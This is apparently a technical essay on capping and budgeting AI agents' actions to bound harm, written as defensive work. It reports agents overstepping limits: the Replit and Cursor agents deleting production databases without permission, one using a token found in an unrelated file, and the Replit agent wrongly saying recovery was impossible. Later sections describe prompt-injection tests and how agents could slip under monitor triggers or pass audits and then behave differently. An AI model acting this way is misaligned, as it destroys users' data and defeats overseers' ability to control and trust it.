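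Small differences take many runs to detect. An operator needs roughly 700 actions under each cap to distinguish a 10 percent share of irreversible actions from a 15 percent share with reasonable confidence, and more if actions within a run tend to be similar. A jump from 10 to 45 percent is detectable within a few runs.

If the agent responds to a cap by packing more effect into each action, lowering that cap may make things worse. The operator should give irreversible actions a separate limit, counted in messages or files, and run the test again. The operator should also repeat the test whenever the model, its tools or its memory changes.

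## When one action can do great harm

If an agent takes at most N actions, and no single action can add more than h to the harm, the total harm is at most

N × h.

A cap limits N, so it limits harm only if something else limits h.

Suppose two agents each have a cap of ten actions an hour. One edits drafts in a system that saves every earlier version, so its worst edit takes someone ten minutes to find and undo. Ten bad edits would take at most 100 minutes to fix, and lowering the cap to one action an hour would cut that to ten minutes. The other agent can delete a customer database that would cost $1 million to rebuild. Its first action can do all the damage, so lowering its cap to one action an hour leaves the worst case at $1 million.

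h has to account for what the agent has already done. Reading a password does no harm by itself, but posting it on a website afterwards does. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that a group of sub-agents can carry out an action that none of them could alone.

### Two databases deleted by single commands

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted his application's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent said it had run one command, "npm run db:push", without permission. In a fuller quotation in 80 Level, the agent also said it had thought the command was safe because another tool had reported "No changes detected".

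The main evidence that one command did the damage is the agent's account, and the agent was unreliable. It wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he later recovered from a backup. The application was a demonstration, though it held real data, and Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work.

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when its login details failed, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token (a string that works like a password) and found one in an unrelated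 file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. One API call then deleted the live database and its backups, which Crane says took nine seconds.

More than 30 hours later, Crane's newest usable backup was three months old, and rental companies had customers at the counter whose bookings had vanished. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company eventually recovered all the data. Crane could not have counted on that, because another customer had lost a volume eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Other victims may have fared worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before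 release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server.

A cap of one action an hour would have allowed either database deletion. It would have slowed the steps that came before, such as the Cursor agent's search for a token, but that helps only if someone is watching and recognizes where those steps lead. A cap is far more effective against many small deletions in a row. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Capped at ten files a minute, it would have deleted about 17 in that time.

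### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value. At about $7,684 a unit, that came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces what happened to the 349 orders in the basket.

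| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each stock blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The firm sold the remaining $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

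The hard limits allowed no more than $2 billion or 200 million shares in any one stock. With 349 stocks, a limit of $2 billion each permits a basket of $698 billion, more than the mistaken order. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million a stock, but that alone would still permit $87 billion. A hard limit on the basket's total would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and London added one, at $4 billion, eleven days after the incident.

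The trader also clicked past several warnings. The order system produced 711 messages in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, and the trader overrode the other 646 with one click. One of those 646 was supposed to show the basket's total value but couldn't because market data was missing. A final window showed that about $196 billion was still to be sold, and the trader clicked "OK".

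Speed limits worked better once selling began. Citigroup's software divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, and it suspended orders that sent messages too quickly. The FCA counts 226 such suspensions. Because each piece was small, limiting the pace also limited the harm. When the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled, the firm had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion that reached this stage.

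### Actions that create later actions

An agent can also do great harm with one small action that sets others in motion. If the mailbox agent creates a rule that forwards all new mail to an outside address, a limiter on tool calls counts one action. At 100 messages a day, the rule discloses 3,000 messages in a month. The rule keeps working after the owner stops the agent, so whoever steps in also has to look for any rules and scheduled jobs the agent left behind.

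If a single action can do up to h harm, an action that creates m later actions can do up to m × h. If a scheduled job has no end date, m has no limit. The operator can require an end date and count every run against the agent's allowance in advance, so a job that deletes 50 messages on each of 30 nights uses 1,500 deletions when it is created. Alternatively, the limiter can count each run when it happens, as long as there is a record of which agent created the job.

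Malhotra (2026), who works on the systems that test and merge code at Anthropic, describes how to trace jobs to the agent that started them in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*. Every request from an agent passes through a proxy, a separate program that adds the agent's identity. The computing cluster attaches the same identity to any job the agent starts, and jobs started by that job inherit it, so they can all draw on one allowance. As with session identifiers, the agent must not be able to choose its own identity.

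The harm from a permission is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the agent will use it. One call that lets the agent make permanent deletions raises h, the harm each later action can do, and one that lets it change its own cap raises N, the number of actions it can take. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, from least to most consequential. Moving money is ninth, changing permissions and production systems is eleventh, and creating sub-agents or giving another agent credentials is twelfth, labeled "amplifying". An operator would do well to require approval for the top two classes, however small the action looks.

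### How rare the dangerous actions are

Anthropic's 2026 study of agents' autonomy found that about 0.8 percent of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, so the figure is an estimate. It also doesn't measure severity, since most such emails do no harm and a reversible change can still shut down a business for a day.

If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent capped at ten actions an hour would still take about three irreversible actions in a 40-hour week. The cap would also slow down more than 120 reversible actions for each irreversible one. Reviewing only the irreversible actions looks much more practical. If the software can identify them, a person who can check 72 requests an hour could review all the irreversible actions from a group of agents that together take 9,000 actions an hour.

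The danger can be just as concentrated within a single call. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that one checkbox or one part of a command can have disproportionate consequences. In a payment, the account number usually matters more than the note to the recipient. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied attacks in which hidden text changes parts of an agent's tool calls. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12 percent of all fields in their tests. A rule that keeps the average failure rate across all fields to 1 percent can therefore allow a rate of

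1% / 0.12 ≈ 8%

in those fields, if all the failures occur there. In one test, a control with an average limit of 10 percent recorded only 2.9 percent overall while letting through every attack on a destination field. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each type of field its own limit.

### Limiting the size of each action

The most direct way to limit h is to refuse any action above a set size. That limit should be close to the size of the largest legitimate job. Citigroup's limit for a single stock was 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader meant to sell, so most of the mistaken orders fell below it. The total size of all actions also needs a limit, as with the $200 transfers.

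Some actions can't be scaled down to stay within a limit. An agent can't delete a tenth of a storage volume, so the rule has to depend on what the volume contains. A host could refuse to delete any volume that a live service is using, which is one of the checks Crane found missing at Railway.

### Charging more credits for riskier actions

A token bucket can deduct more credits for actions that can do more harm. Suppose the mailbox agent's bucket holds 60 credits and refills at six a minute. In the 11 minutes the owner needs to step in, the agent can use at most 60 + 6 × 11 = 126 credits. The table shows how many times the agent could take each action if it did nothing else.

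| Action | Credits | Most in 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read a message | 0 | No limit |
| Archive a message | 1 | 126 |
| Move a message to the trash | 5 | 25 |
| Delete a message permanently | 20 | 6 |
| Email someone new | 30 | 4 |

If the agent archives 30 newsletters at once, it has 30 credits left, and five minutes later the bucket is full again. It then uses 30 credits to email a new contact and 20 to permanently delete a message, which leaves ten. It can archive ten more messages immediately, or wait 100 seconds until it has enough credits for another permanent deletion.

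As with a budget in dollars, the total harm in a period t is at most

k × (b + rt),

where b + rt is the most credits the agent can use and k is again the highest ratio of harm to price. One underpriced action therefore weakens the whole limit. If a permanent deletion does as much harm as 100 archived messages but costs only 20 times as much, the bound is five times looser than the archive price suggests. An attacker who controls the agent would choose that action.

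A credit limit can't prevent a single catastrophic action if the agent's bucket can hold enough credits for it. Suppose the bucket holds at most 60 credits and deleting the whole mailbox uses all 60. The agent can then delete the mailbox whenever the bucket is full. Raising the requirement to 61 would simply ban the action, since the agent could never have enough credits.

### A separate budget for irreversible actions

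Credits also let an agent skip harmless actions that use few credits and save them for actions that use many. A separate budget for the riskier actions prevents this. The owner might let the agent archive any number of messages but permanently delete only three a day, no matter how few it archives.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0, for a database lookup, to 1, for transmitting authorization to release a weapon. The agent keeps a running total, and when it reaches the limit, the agent must pause until a person renews its authorization. The agent also shows the operator its planned calls and how much of the budget they would use.

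As written, the rule lets the agent exceed its limit. With a limit of 3 and a running total of 2.9, the agent can still take an action that scores 1 and finish at 3.9. Checking the new total before each action would fix that. More seriously, the scale measures whether anyone can undo an action, not how bad it is. Permanently deleting a spam message would also score 1, or close to it. The budget therefore limits the number of irreversible actions but doesn't reduce h, so an action like a weapons release needs its own rule.

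### Asking what can be undone and who will notice

Malhotra's proposal grew out of an accident in which an agent deleted about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. The agent was deleting jobs it had classified as no longer useful when a fault removed the filter from its search, which then matched every job. It was using Malhotra's own credentials, so he could have deleted the same jobs himself.

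He suggests setting an agent's limits according to how much it can do, how quickly, what it can undo itself and who will notice. These factors correspond closely to the exposure calculation. The amount, the speed and the time it takes someone to notice determine N, and the ability to undo an action reduces h.

Malhotra compares two actions on an automated test of new code to judge who will notice a mistake. If an agent wrongly turns the test back on, the test fails visibly and a person can switch it off again. If the agent wrongly turns the test off, a bug passes through while everything looks fine. He lets agents turn tests back on but leaves turning them off to a person. Some mailbox mistakes are also harder to notice than others. The owner will soon see a newsletter that the agent wrongly moved to the inbox, but may not discover for months that a filter is hiding warnings from the bank.

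He asks whether the agent could restore the previous state by itself, and how much damage a mistake would do. If the agent can't restore it, or the possible damage is too great, a second person has to approve the action. After the accident, a neighboring team limited deletions per hour for each type of resource and each section of the system. A person can bypass the limit in an emergency, but not from inside an agent's session.

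### Approval by someone else

The approval has to come from someone other than whoever started the action. At Citigroup, the trader who had made the mistake also gave the final confirmation. Because of missing data, a field the trader had checked earlier happened to show the expected 58 million, and the trader then clicked "OK" on a window that showed about $196 billion. Crane's suggestions for protecting a database include making the user type the volume's name and confirming by text message. An agent could easily type the name, so the text message is safer if the agent can't read the messages.

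*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action and calls reversibility the most important. It also compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If an attack on a network requires a response in ten seconds and a review takes a minute, no one can review the response in time, so the operator has to automate it or do without it.

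Approval doesn't reduce the harm of a wrong decision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorized it.

### Making actions reversible

When PocketOS lost its database, Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the API would also keep them for 48 hours. An agent can still make a service unavailable by deleting its volume, but the owner has two days to restore the volume. The delay slows very little legitimate work, because people rarely need a volume deleted immediately.

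The agent must not be able to delete the backups along with the original data. At PocketOS, one call deleted the volume and made its backups appear unavailable. Railway now delays deleting backups too. People also need to know that recovery is possible and to check for themselves, as Lemkin did when Replit's agent told him recovery was impossible.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and its software asks for approval by default for three of them. The software doesn't make backups itself, so the paper treats reversibility as a commitment that someone has to keep. It also notes that undoing can fail, since deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it, and replacing a damaged file with a saved copy can erase changes a colleague has made since.

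### The remedies applied to the incidents

The table estimates what each remedy would have done in four of these incidents.

| Remedy | Replit | PocketOS | Malhotra's cleanup agent | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of ten actions an hour | No help | No help | Stops after 10 jobs if it counts jobs, not calls | No help if it counts the basket as one action |
| Size limit | Works if the database refuses to erase many rows at once | Works if the host refuses to delete a volume in use | No help if it checks each job separately | Works if it covers the whole basket |
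| Riskier actions cost more credits | Works only if the command costs more than the bucket holds | Works only if the call costs more than the bucket holds | Limits the number of jobs lost | Works if credits follow the value in dollars |
| Separate budget for irreversible actions | Works only if the budget is zero | Works only if the budget is zero | Limits the number of jobs lost | Little help, unless it counts dollars |
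| Another person's approval | Works if the limiter recognizes the command as dangerous | Works if the host requires it | Works if the approver sees that the list contains every job | Probably works, since the total was on the screen |
| Undo | Restored the data | Would have restored service much sooner | Can't recover unsaved progress | Can't reverse completed sales |

For PocketOS, most of these controls would have worked only if Railway had enforced them. The agent contacted Railway directly with a token it had found, so it could have bypassed a limiter on its ordinary tools. In Replit's case, the name of the command didn't mention deletion, so a rule that required approval for anything called "delete" wouldn't have covered it.

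### Judging an action's effect in advance

A command's effect often depends on facts that don't appear in the command. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The cleanup agent's search was harmless until its filter disappeared.

Language models often take actions that they can identify as dangerous when the risk is described in general terms. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, using 328 situations in which an agent had already behaved riskily in a simulation. The models recognized the risk more than 98 percent of the time when the researchers described it in general terms. They recognized it 78 percent of the time on average when shown the full record of the agent's actions, but acted safely only 13 percent of the time when placed in the same situation.

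Tang and colleagues then had a second copy of each model restate the situation in general terms and check every proposed action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behavior rose from 18 to 80 percent. The models are old, and every test was a case where some agent had gone wrong, so failure rates would be lower in ordinary work. But a checker that misses a fifth of such cases can't be the only protection for a production database.

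Another approach is to check what an action would do before it takes effect. A database can count the rows a command would erase, and Railway's dashboard can collect changes for a person to review before they go live. This works well for changes inside one system but less well for an email, whose effect depends on what the recipient does with it.

Some researchers have tried to define the size of an effect in a way that doesn't require a list of harms. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give an agent a set of extra goals and penalize actions that change how well it could achieve them. For each extra goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could expect to do at that goal after taking action a. The penalty is

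the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

and the agent chooses the action with the highest value for its real task after subtracting the penalty times a constant, λ.

Suppose the mailbox agent's task is to empty the inbox, and its extra goals are to find an invoice, list last year's contacts and reconstruct an old conversation. It could score 80, 70 and 90 on these if it did nothing. Permanently deleting every message would reduce all three scores to zero, a penalty of 240. Archiving the messages would make the searches slightly slower, a penalty of 6. Deleting earns 10 points for the task and archiving earns 9. If λ is 0.1, deleting scores 10 − 24 = −14 and archiving scores 9 − 0.6 = 8.4, so the agent archives. The penalty also applies when an action makes the agent more capable, so it discourages an agent from giving itself new permissions.

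In small grid games, this method kept agents from pushing a box into a corner where they could not get it out, and from disabling their own off switch, even when Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random. But the penalty measures what the agent could do afterwards, so it can miss harm to people. For example, forwarding a password to a stranger barely changes the agent's ability to search the mailbox, so the penalty would be close to zero. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent could also avoid the penalty by building a second agent to do the damaging work while its own abilities stay the same.

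The method also depends on the agent's predictions. In a small game, an agent can learn the value of every action by trying it many times, but it can't practise deleting a company's database. An agent that wrongly classifies a storage volume as part of a test environment would calculate a small penalty for deleting it and delete it.

An operator can avoid relying on predictions by keeping the agent away from anything too valuable to lose. At the time of Lemkin's accident, Replit used one database for testing and live use. Replit now gives each published application a separate production database and connects the agent to the development copy, so the same mistaken command would normally erase only test data.

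## Fixed caps and caps that adjust to risk

Few operators can keep an agent away from everything valuable, so most still need a cap and have to choose between a fixed one and one that adapts to risk. A fixed cap allows the same number of actions whatever the agent is doing. A risk-adaptive cap tightens when the agent's actions look dangerous and loosens when they look safe.

Suppose the mailbox's owner compares a fixed cap of 30 calls a minute with an adaptive one. The adaptive cap is normally 60 calls a minute, but it falls to 5 for half an hour once the agent makes three unusual write calls within a minute. The owner counts permanent deletions and emails to strangers as unusual. Each call handles one message, and the owner needs 11 minutes to stop an agent that goes wrong.

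| Time | What the agent tries to do | Fixed cap | Adaptive cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Archive 200 newsletters at 20 a minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 11:00 | Read 1,200 old messages as fast as possible | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 14:00 | Obey a hidden instruction to delete 25 messages a minute | 275 deleted | About 57 deleted |
| 16:00 | Send 40 invitations to new people, as the owner asked | Under 2 minutes | Over 7 minutes |
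| 18:00 | Obey a hidden instruction to delete 2 messages a minute | 22 deleted | 22 deleted |

The adaptive cap saves 20 minutes of reading and more than 200 messages. It also slows the harmless invitations because they look like the start of an attack. Neither cap affects the slow deletions at 18:00.

### A fixed cap that users hardly noticed

Williamson proposed a fixed cap in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) to stop computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson therefore limited only connections to new machines.

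*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle that keeps a list of the last five machines contacted. Connections to those machines go through without delay. When the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue, which releases one new address a second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections. Because the throttle delays connections before it blocks any, a false alarm usually makes the user wait a second or two.

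If a worm tries s new machines a second, the queue grows by s − 1 a second and fills after about

100 / (s − 1) seconds.

For a worm that tries 20 machines a second, the calculated time to stop it is 5.3 seconds, and Twycross and Williamson measured 5.4. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection. It stopped SQL Slammer, which tried 850 machines a second, before the worm made any connections.

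They also released Nimda on a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it, but with throttles on three-quarters, it reached only about half the network in that time and had not infected every machine after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it could not spread. A throttle stops a machine from infecting others but does not protect the machine itself, so the benefit depends on how many machines have one.

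Colleagues who installed the throttle reported no problems. In a simulation with recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's own network, most connections passed without delay and the throttle never flagged legitimate traffic as a worm. These preliminary results suggest that a fixed cap can disrupt normal use very little if it counts the right kind of action.

The formula shows that the throttle is weak against slow worms. A worm that tries two new machines a second fills the queue in 100 seconds, after reaching about 100 machines, but one that tries a single new machine each second never fills it and can contact 86,400 machines in a day. Twycross and Williamson tested nothing slower than 20 new machines a second. Still, the throttle would limit even a worm as fast as SQL Slammer to one new machine a second, which would give people far longer to respond.

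Williamson and Parry state in *Virus throttling for instant messaging* that throttling works only if a spreading virus produces traffic significantly different from normal traffic. Fast worms easily meet this condition, but an AI agent's harmful actions often don't, because deleting 300 invoices takes the same calls at the same speed as deleting 300 spam messages. A fixed cap slows both equally. To slow only the invoice deletions, the limiter needs some other evidence of risk.

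### What makes an adaptive limit tighten

A sudden rise in speed is one kind of evidence. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run and gives each a risk score. Part of the score comes from the agent's recent behavior in the session. Ten calls to one tool within 5 seconds set that part to 2. Twenty calls to one tool within 60 seconds, or 60 calls in all, set it to at least 1. Operators can change all these numbers.

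In the strict configuration that the researchers tested, the score is

(0.40 × danger + 0.25 × session + 0.15 × distrust) × (1 + 0.70 × injection / 3),

where danger is the highest of three ratings, for the tool, its target and the command. Distrust reflects how little the operator trusts the agent's setting, and injection measures signs of hidden instructions. A score of 0.50 counts as medium risk, 1.20 as high and 1.80 as critical.

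The fastest burst therefore adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.50, which is just enough to reach medium risk by itself. The other two triggers can add as little as 0.25, which doesn't change the risk level unless something else is suspicious. An action with a danger rating of 2 scores 0.80 on its own and 1.30 during the fastest burst, which moves it from medium to high risk.

When the score rises, ClawSentry examines the action more closely instead of slowing the agent. It checks the action first with fixed rules, then with a language model, and finally with a second agent that can read files but not change them. It can then allow the action, block it or hold it for a person. An operator who wanted an adaptive cap could use the same score to set the limiter's rate, but would have to adjust the triggers first. For example, a mailbox agent that archives 20 newsletters a minute would keep setting off the second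 trigger.

RATION, the framework from Du and colleagues, avoids that problem by comparing the agent with earlier runs of similar tasks. It sorts past requests into categories and sets its thresholds for the number of calls, write calls and tokens at the 95th percentile of the runs that nobody attacked.

Suppose 95 percent of past mailbox clean-ups made 20 write calls or fewer. When the agent proposes a 21st, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider whether the task needs it. The threshold then rises by half, to 30, so the call goes through if the agent proposes it again. The next thresholds are 45, 67 and 101, so an agent that proposes each held call again can make 100 write calls after four holds. Limits that the user has stated, such as three emails, do not rise.

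These thresholds apply to totals for a task, not to speed, so an agent can't avoid them by working slowly. They also cause some false alarms by design. If future runs resemble past ones, about 5 percent of harmless runs will exceed each threshold. With three thresholds, roughly 5 to 15 percent will be held at least once.

A third approach gives each task a budget of risk. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), each task starts with 20 points. Before an action, the software samples 200 possible outcomes, estimates how bad each would be, and averages the worst 5 percent or so, with the most weight on the very worst. If the result exceeds the remaining points, the software rejects the action and the agent tries something else. After three failed retries, the task ends. As with the credits for riskier actions in the mailbox example, each dangerous step reduces what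 the agent can do later.

Fixed rules determine part of the number of points each action uses, and a language model adjusts that number. Under the rules alone, a low-risk read uses at least 0.4 points, so 50 reads would use up the whole 20-point budget. A critical, irreversible action needs at least 26.4 points, so it could never run. An operator would want to block that action, but the limit on reads would stop the mailbox agent long before it had read 1,000 messages.

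### Harm prevented and useful work lost

Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four sets of tasks. The table gives results without RATION and then with it.

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
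| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION prevented most of the harm with little loss of usefulness, but its adaptive thresholds accounted for only a small part of the improvement. On AgentDyn, limits taken from the user's request cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7 to 9.1 percent. Adding a list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9 percent, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4 percent. The thresholds also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.0 to 63.3 percent, though the margin of error is about 12 points either way. On a group of telecommunications tasks from DTap, the thresholds prevented no further attacks.

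The exact threshold hardly mattered. On AgentDyn, 1.1 percent of attacks succeeded with thresholds at the 80th percentile and 1.0 percent with thresholds at the highest count in any past run. Attacked runs tended to use more calls and tokens than normal ones, sometimes many more, so even a loose threshold caught them. A different rule would have to catch an attack that needs only one email.

In tests of ClawSentry, the attacks usually came from a malicious add-on package that the agent had installed. Across five combinations of agent and model, 33.5 to 49.7 percent of attacks succeeded without ClawSentry, and 9.1 to 15.0 percent succeeded with it. On a separate set of harmless tasks, agents using ClawSentry completed 98.7 percent as many as they did without it.

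ClawSentry reduced completion of legitimate tasks more when a malicious package was present. In a sample of 60 such cases, agents completed 31.7 percent of the legitimate tasks without ClawSentry and 25.0 percent with it, a difference of four tasks. The test counted every action held for a person's decision as blocked, so agents might have completed some of those four tasks if someone had answered the requests.

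In tests by Wang and colleagues, removing the review of new packages raised the attack success rate by 11 points, and removing the memory of already refused actions raised it by 6.6 points. They did not remove the three speed triggers, so the results don't show how much the triggers help.

A limiter's refusals can also cause harm. Du and colleagues ran agents on harmless tasks in which a website refused requests because of its own rate limit. Without a defense, the agents did something unsafe in 11.1 percent of runs, such as searching more widely than the user had authorized. Judging from the percentages, this was probably two of only 18 runs. With the RATION defense, no runs were unsafe. An operator who tightens a cap in the middle of a task should still tell the agent why, and that it must wait instead of looking for another route.

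### The cap inherits the errors of the risk score

An adaptive cap slows harmless work when the risk score is too high and lets harmful work through when the score is too low. Pan and colleagues report both kinds of error for several defenses on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The false-positive rate is meant to be the share of harmless cases that a defense flags, and the false-negative rate the share of harmful cases it misses.

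Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 5 are harmful. The last two columns apply the published rates to those calls.

| Defense | False positives | False negatives | Harmless calls slowed | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' method | 36.7% | 3.9% | 3,666 | 0.2 |
| Progent | 37.3% | 46.5% | 3,726 | 2.3 |
| Firewalls | 47.2% | 12.7% | 4,719 | 0.6 |
| GuardAgent | 65.1% | 5.0% | 6,504 | 0.3 |
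| DRIFT | 69.4% | 15.8% | 6,937 | 0.8 |
| Sentinel | 89.8% | 5.0% | 8,977 | 0.2 |

The best method would usually catch all five harmful calls, but it would also slow about 3,670 harmless ones, so only about one flagged call in 760 would be harmful. A person checking 72 requests an hour would need 51 hours to check them all, and would probably stop paying attention well before the end.

Harmful calls are so rare in this example that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.4 percent for one flagged call in ten to be harmful.

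The published rates are based on whole tasks and attacks, though, rather than individual calls. Each false-positive rate is 100 percent minus the share of tasks that the agent completed, and each false-negative rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. Pan and colleagues list a false-positive rate of 43.3 percent for an agent with no defense, which flagged nothing but failed that share of its tasks. Their method's rate of 36.7 percent therefore includes ordinary failures, and the share of harmless calls it flags could be much lower.

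The rates also depend on the model and the tasks. By the same calculation, Pan and colleagues' method has 23.6 percent false positives and 1.4 percent false negatives with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. In Du and colleagues' tests, an agent protected by Progent completed 80.9 percent of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo but only 6.7 percent on AgentDyn, where the agent must change its plans as it learns more.

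Real attackers can also study the defense, which few benchmarks allow. Du and colleagues let an automated attacker run each task up to 200 times and improve its hidden instructions after each attempt. On the telecommunications tasks, its success rate against RATION was 15.7 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the standard attacks. All the successful attacks worked by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2 percent.

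*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) measured errors on single actions, which is closer to what an adaptive cap depends on. Its software chose the right response (allow, warn, block or send for review) for 95.0 percent of 300 test actions, but assigned the right risk level to only 73.7 percent. The second figure matters more for a cap that sets a different limit for each risk level, because such a cap would apply the wrong limit to about a quarter of these actions.

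An operator can get better figures by running the risk score on a week of the agent's own past calls and counting the harmless ones it would have flagged. The operator still has to plant attacks to find out how many harmful calls the score would miss, because a normal week may contain none.

### Limits that loosen as an agent earns trust

Some adaptive caps start low and rise as the agent shows it is reliable. The simplest version raises the cap after a period without incidents, much as model providers raise a customer's usage tier as the customer spends more.

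A clean record is limited evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent has taken 1,000 actions and none was harmful, its true rate of harmful actions could still be about 0.3 percent, by a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of actions. That rate would mean about 30 harmful actions in the next 10,000. The rule applies only if future work resembles past work. A month of sorting newsletters without error is little evidence of how an agent will respond to its first email with hidden instructions.

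Raising a cap as an agent gains trust also increases the damage that a failure can do. Suppose a cap on deletions starts at 10 a minute and doubles after each week without an incident. After four weeks it allows 160 a minute, so in the 11 minutes that the owner needs to stop it, the agent can delete 1,760 messages instead of 110. This can happen without any planning by the agent, because an attacker who takes control of it in the fifth week also gets the higher cap.

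Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes that agents that make contracts and spend money should have their limits raised only after they pass an audit. The audit tests whether an agent keeps to its instructions when they are compressed, rejects invented facts, and changes its position when given good reason to. The agent's weakest result sets its level, and each level has a ceiling on the total penalties the agent could owe at one time. Changing the model cancels the agent's certification. A high-level agent can't lend its privileges to a sub-agent, which needs its own certification for the work.

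Certificates also lose value over time. Baxi multiplies each audit score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the audit and λ sets how fast the score declines. Suppose an agent scores 0.9, its level requires 0.7 and λ is 1 percent a day. The agent drops below that level after 25 days unless it passes a new audit. Random audits can demote it sooner.

Baxi proves that an agent under these rules can't increase its exposure without improving its audited scores. The proof doesn't show that an agent with good scores will behave well, since an agent that can recognize an audit could pass it and act differently afterwards. Auditing at random times helps only if the agent can't distinguish the audit from ordinary work.

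### Which kind is safer

A fixed cap is easier to predict and check than an adaptive one. The operator can calculate the exposure before the agent starts, and an auditor can compare the log with a single number. To check an adaptive cap, the auditor also needs the risk score at each moment and the version of the software that produced it. A fixed cap also still works when the risk score is wrong or the service that calculates it is down.

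An adaptive cap restricts an agent less in ordinary use because it can stay high until something looks wrong. But if the trigger never fires, the agent can keep doing damage at the higher rate. Suppose an agent deletes messages as fast as it can for the 11 minutes the owner needs to stop it. The table compares a fixed cap of 30 deletions a minute with an adaptive cap that allows 60 a minute and falls to 5 when the trigger fires.

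| Cap on deletions | Trigger fires after 30 seconds | Trigger never fires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 a minute | 330 deleted | 330 deleted |
| Adaptive, from 60 to 5 a minute | 83 deleted | 660 deleted |
| Adaptive, from 30 to 5 a minute | 68 deleted | 330 deleted |

The cap that starts at 60 does better on average than the fixed cap if it misses fewer than 43 percent of incidents, but its worst case is twice as bad. An owner who can restore deleted messages might accept that, while one who can't should care more about the right-hand column.

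An agent can also stay below the triggers, whether it knows about them or not. With ClawSentry's default settings, an agent that spreads its work over four tools can make 59 calls a minute, or 3,540 an hour, without setting off any of the three speed triggers. In the tested configuration, the monitor stops counting a high-risk action after five minutes, so if an agent waits longer than that between such actions, the count is back at zero before each one. The slow worm escapes the virus throttle in much the same way.

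### An adaptive cap under a fixed ceiling

The last row of the table combines the two. The limiter calculates an adaptive cap from the risk score, but never allows more than a fixed ceiling:

cap = the smaller of the ceiling and the adaptive cap.

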